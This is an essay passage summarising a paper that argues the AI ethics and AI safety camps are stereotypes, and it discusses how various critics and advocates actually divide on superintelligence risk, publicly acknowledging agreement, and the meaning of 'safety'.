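Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) argue in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* that "AI ethics" and "AI safety", the two sides often named in this dispute, are stereotypes. People differ on many questions, such as whether AI will soon do most paid work, whether intelligence is measurable, and whether the power of AI companies is undemocratic. A person's answer to one of these doesn't settle their answers to the others.

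The people in this dispute don't divide neatly into two camps. Torres thinks a superintelligence would probably kill everyone, as Soares does, but agrees with Bender that nobody is close to building one. Bender told her listeners that it will never happen. Bengio and Moore signed the same statement, Bengio because he wants to reach superintelligence safely and Moore because he considers it immoral. Sorting them into two camps would put Torres with Bender and Moore with Bengio, which gets their views on a permanent ban almost exactly wrong.

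Bristow and colleagues think one disagreement causes many of the others. People in AI safety generally expect that somebody will eventually build autonomous agents that nobody can control, whereas people in AI ethics think this is very unlikely or impossible in the foreseeable future. This disagreement affects how much money each side thinks the problem deserves and whether it believes the other side is sincere. People who find a danger absurd will naturally look for some other reason why others keep talking about it.

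Bristow and colleagues suggest that the two sides test factual disputes together where they can, and that people say publicly when they agree with an opponent, which makes them "surprising validators". Readers take unexpected agreement seriously, which is why Bristow and colleagues recommend it and why the critics fear lending their credibility to FLI. The suggestion works better when the agreement is narrow. Readers can see exactly what a halt advocate has conceded to Gebru if the shared statement is "Companies should disclose their training data", whereas "we must keep humans in charge" could mean almost anything.

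Bristow and colleagues also borrow the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between a general concept, such as justice, and the particular conceptions people have of it. They suggest that the ideas Gebru and Torres attack belong to one conception of AI safety, with its own view of AGI's place in history. A person could reject that conception and still want AI to be safe. On this view, the critics can reject longtermism without leaving the word "safety" to FLI.

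Gebru and Torres could accept that much, since their call for well-scoped systems is itself a proposal about safety. They would be less likely to accept that most people in the field support a shared vision, which Bristow and colleagues believe but give no evidence for. Bristow and colleagues write that some people in AI ethics would first like the other side to admit that talk of extinction helps technology companies, whether or not the danger is real. A halt advocate could concede this without giving up any demands. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, came close to doing so. He told the Inquirer that safety advocates don't raise the alarm to help the companies, but that many risk being "too cozy" with them and too reluctant to propose anything that would really hurt them.
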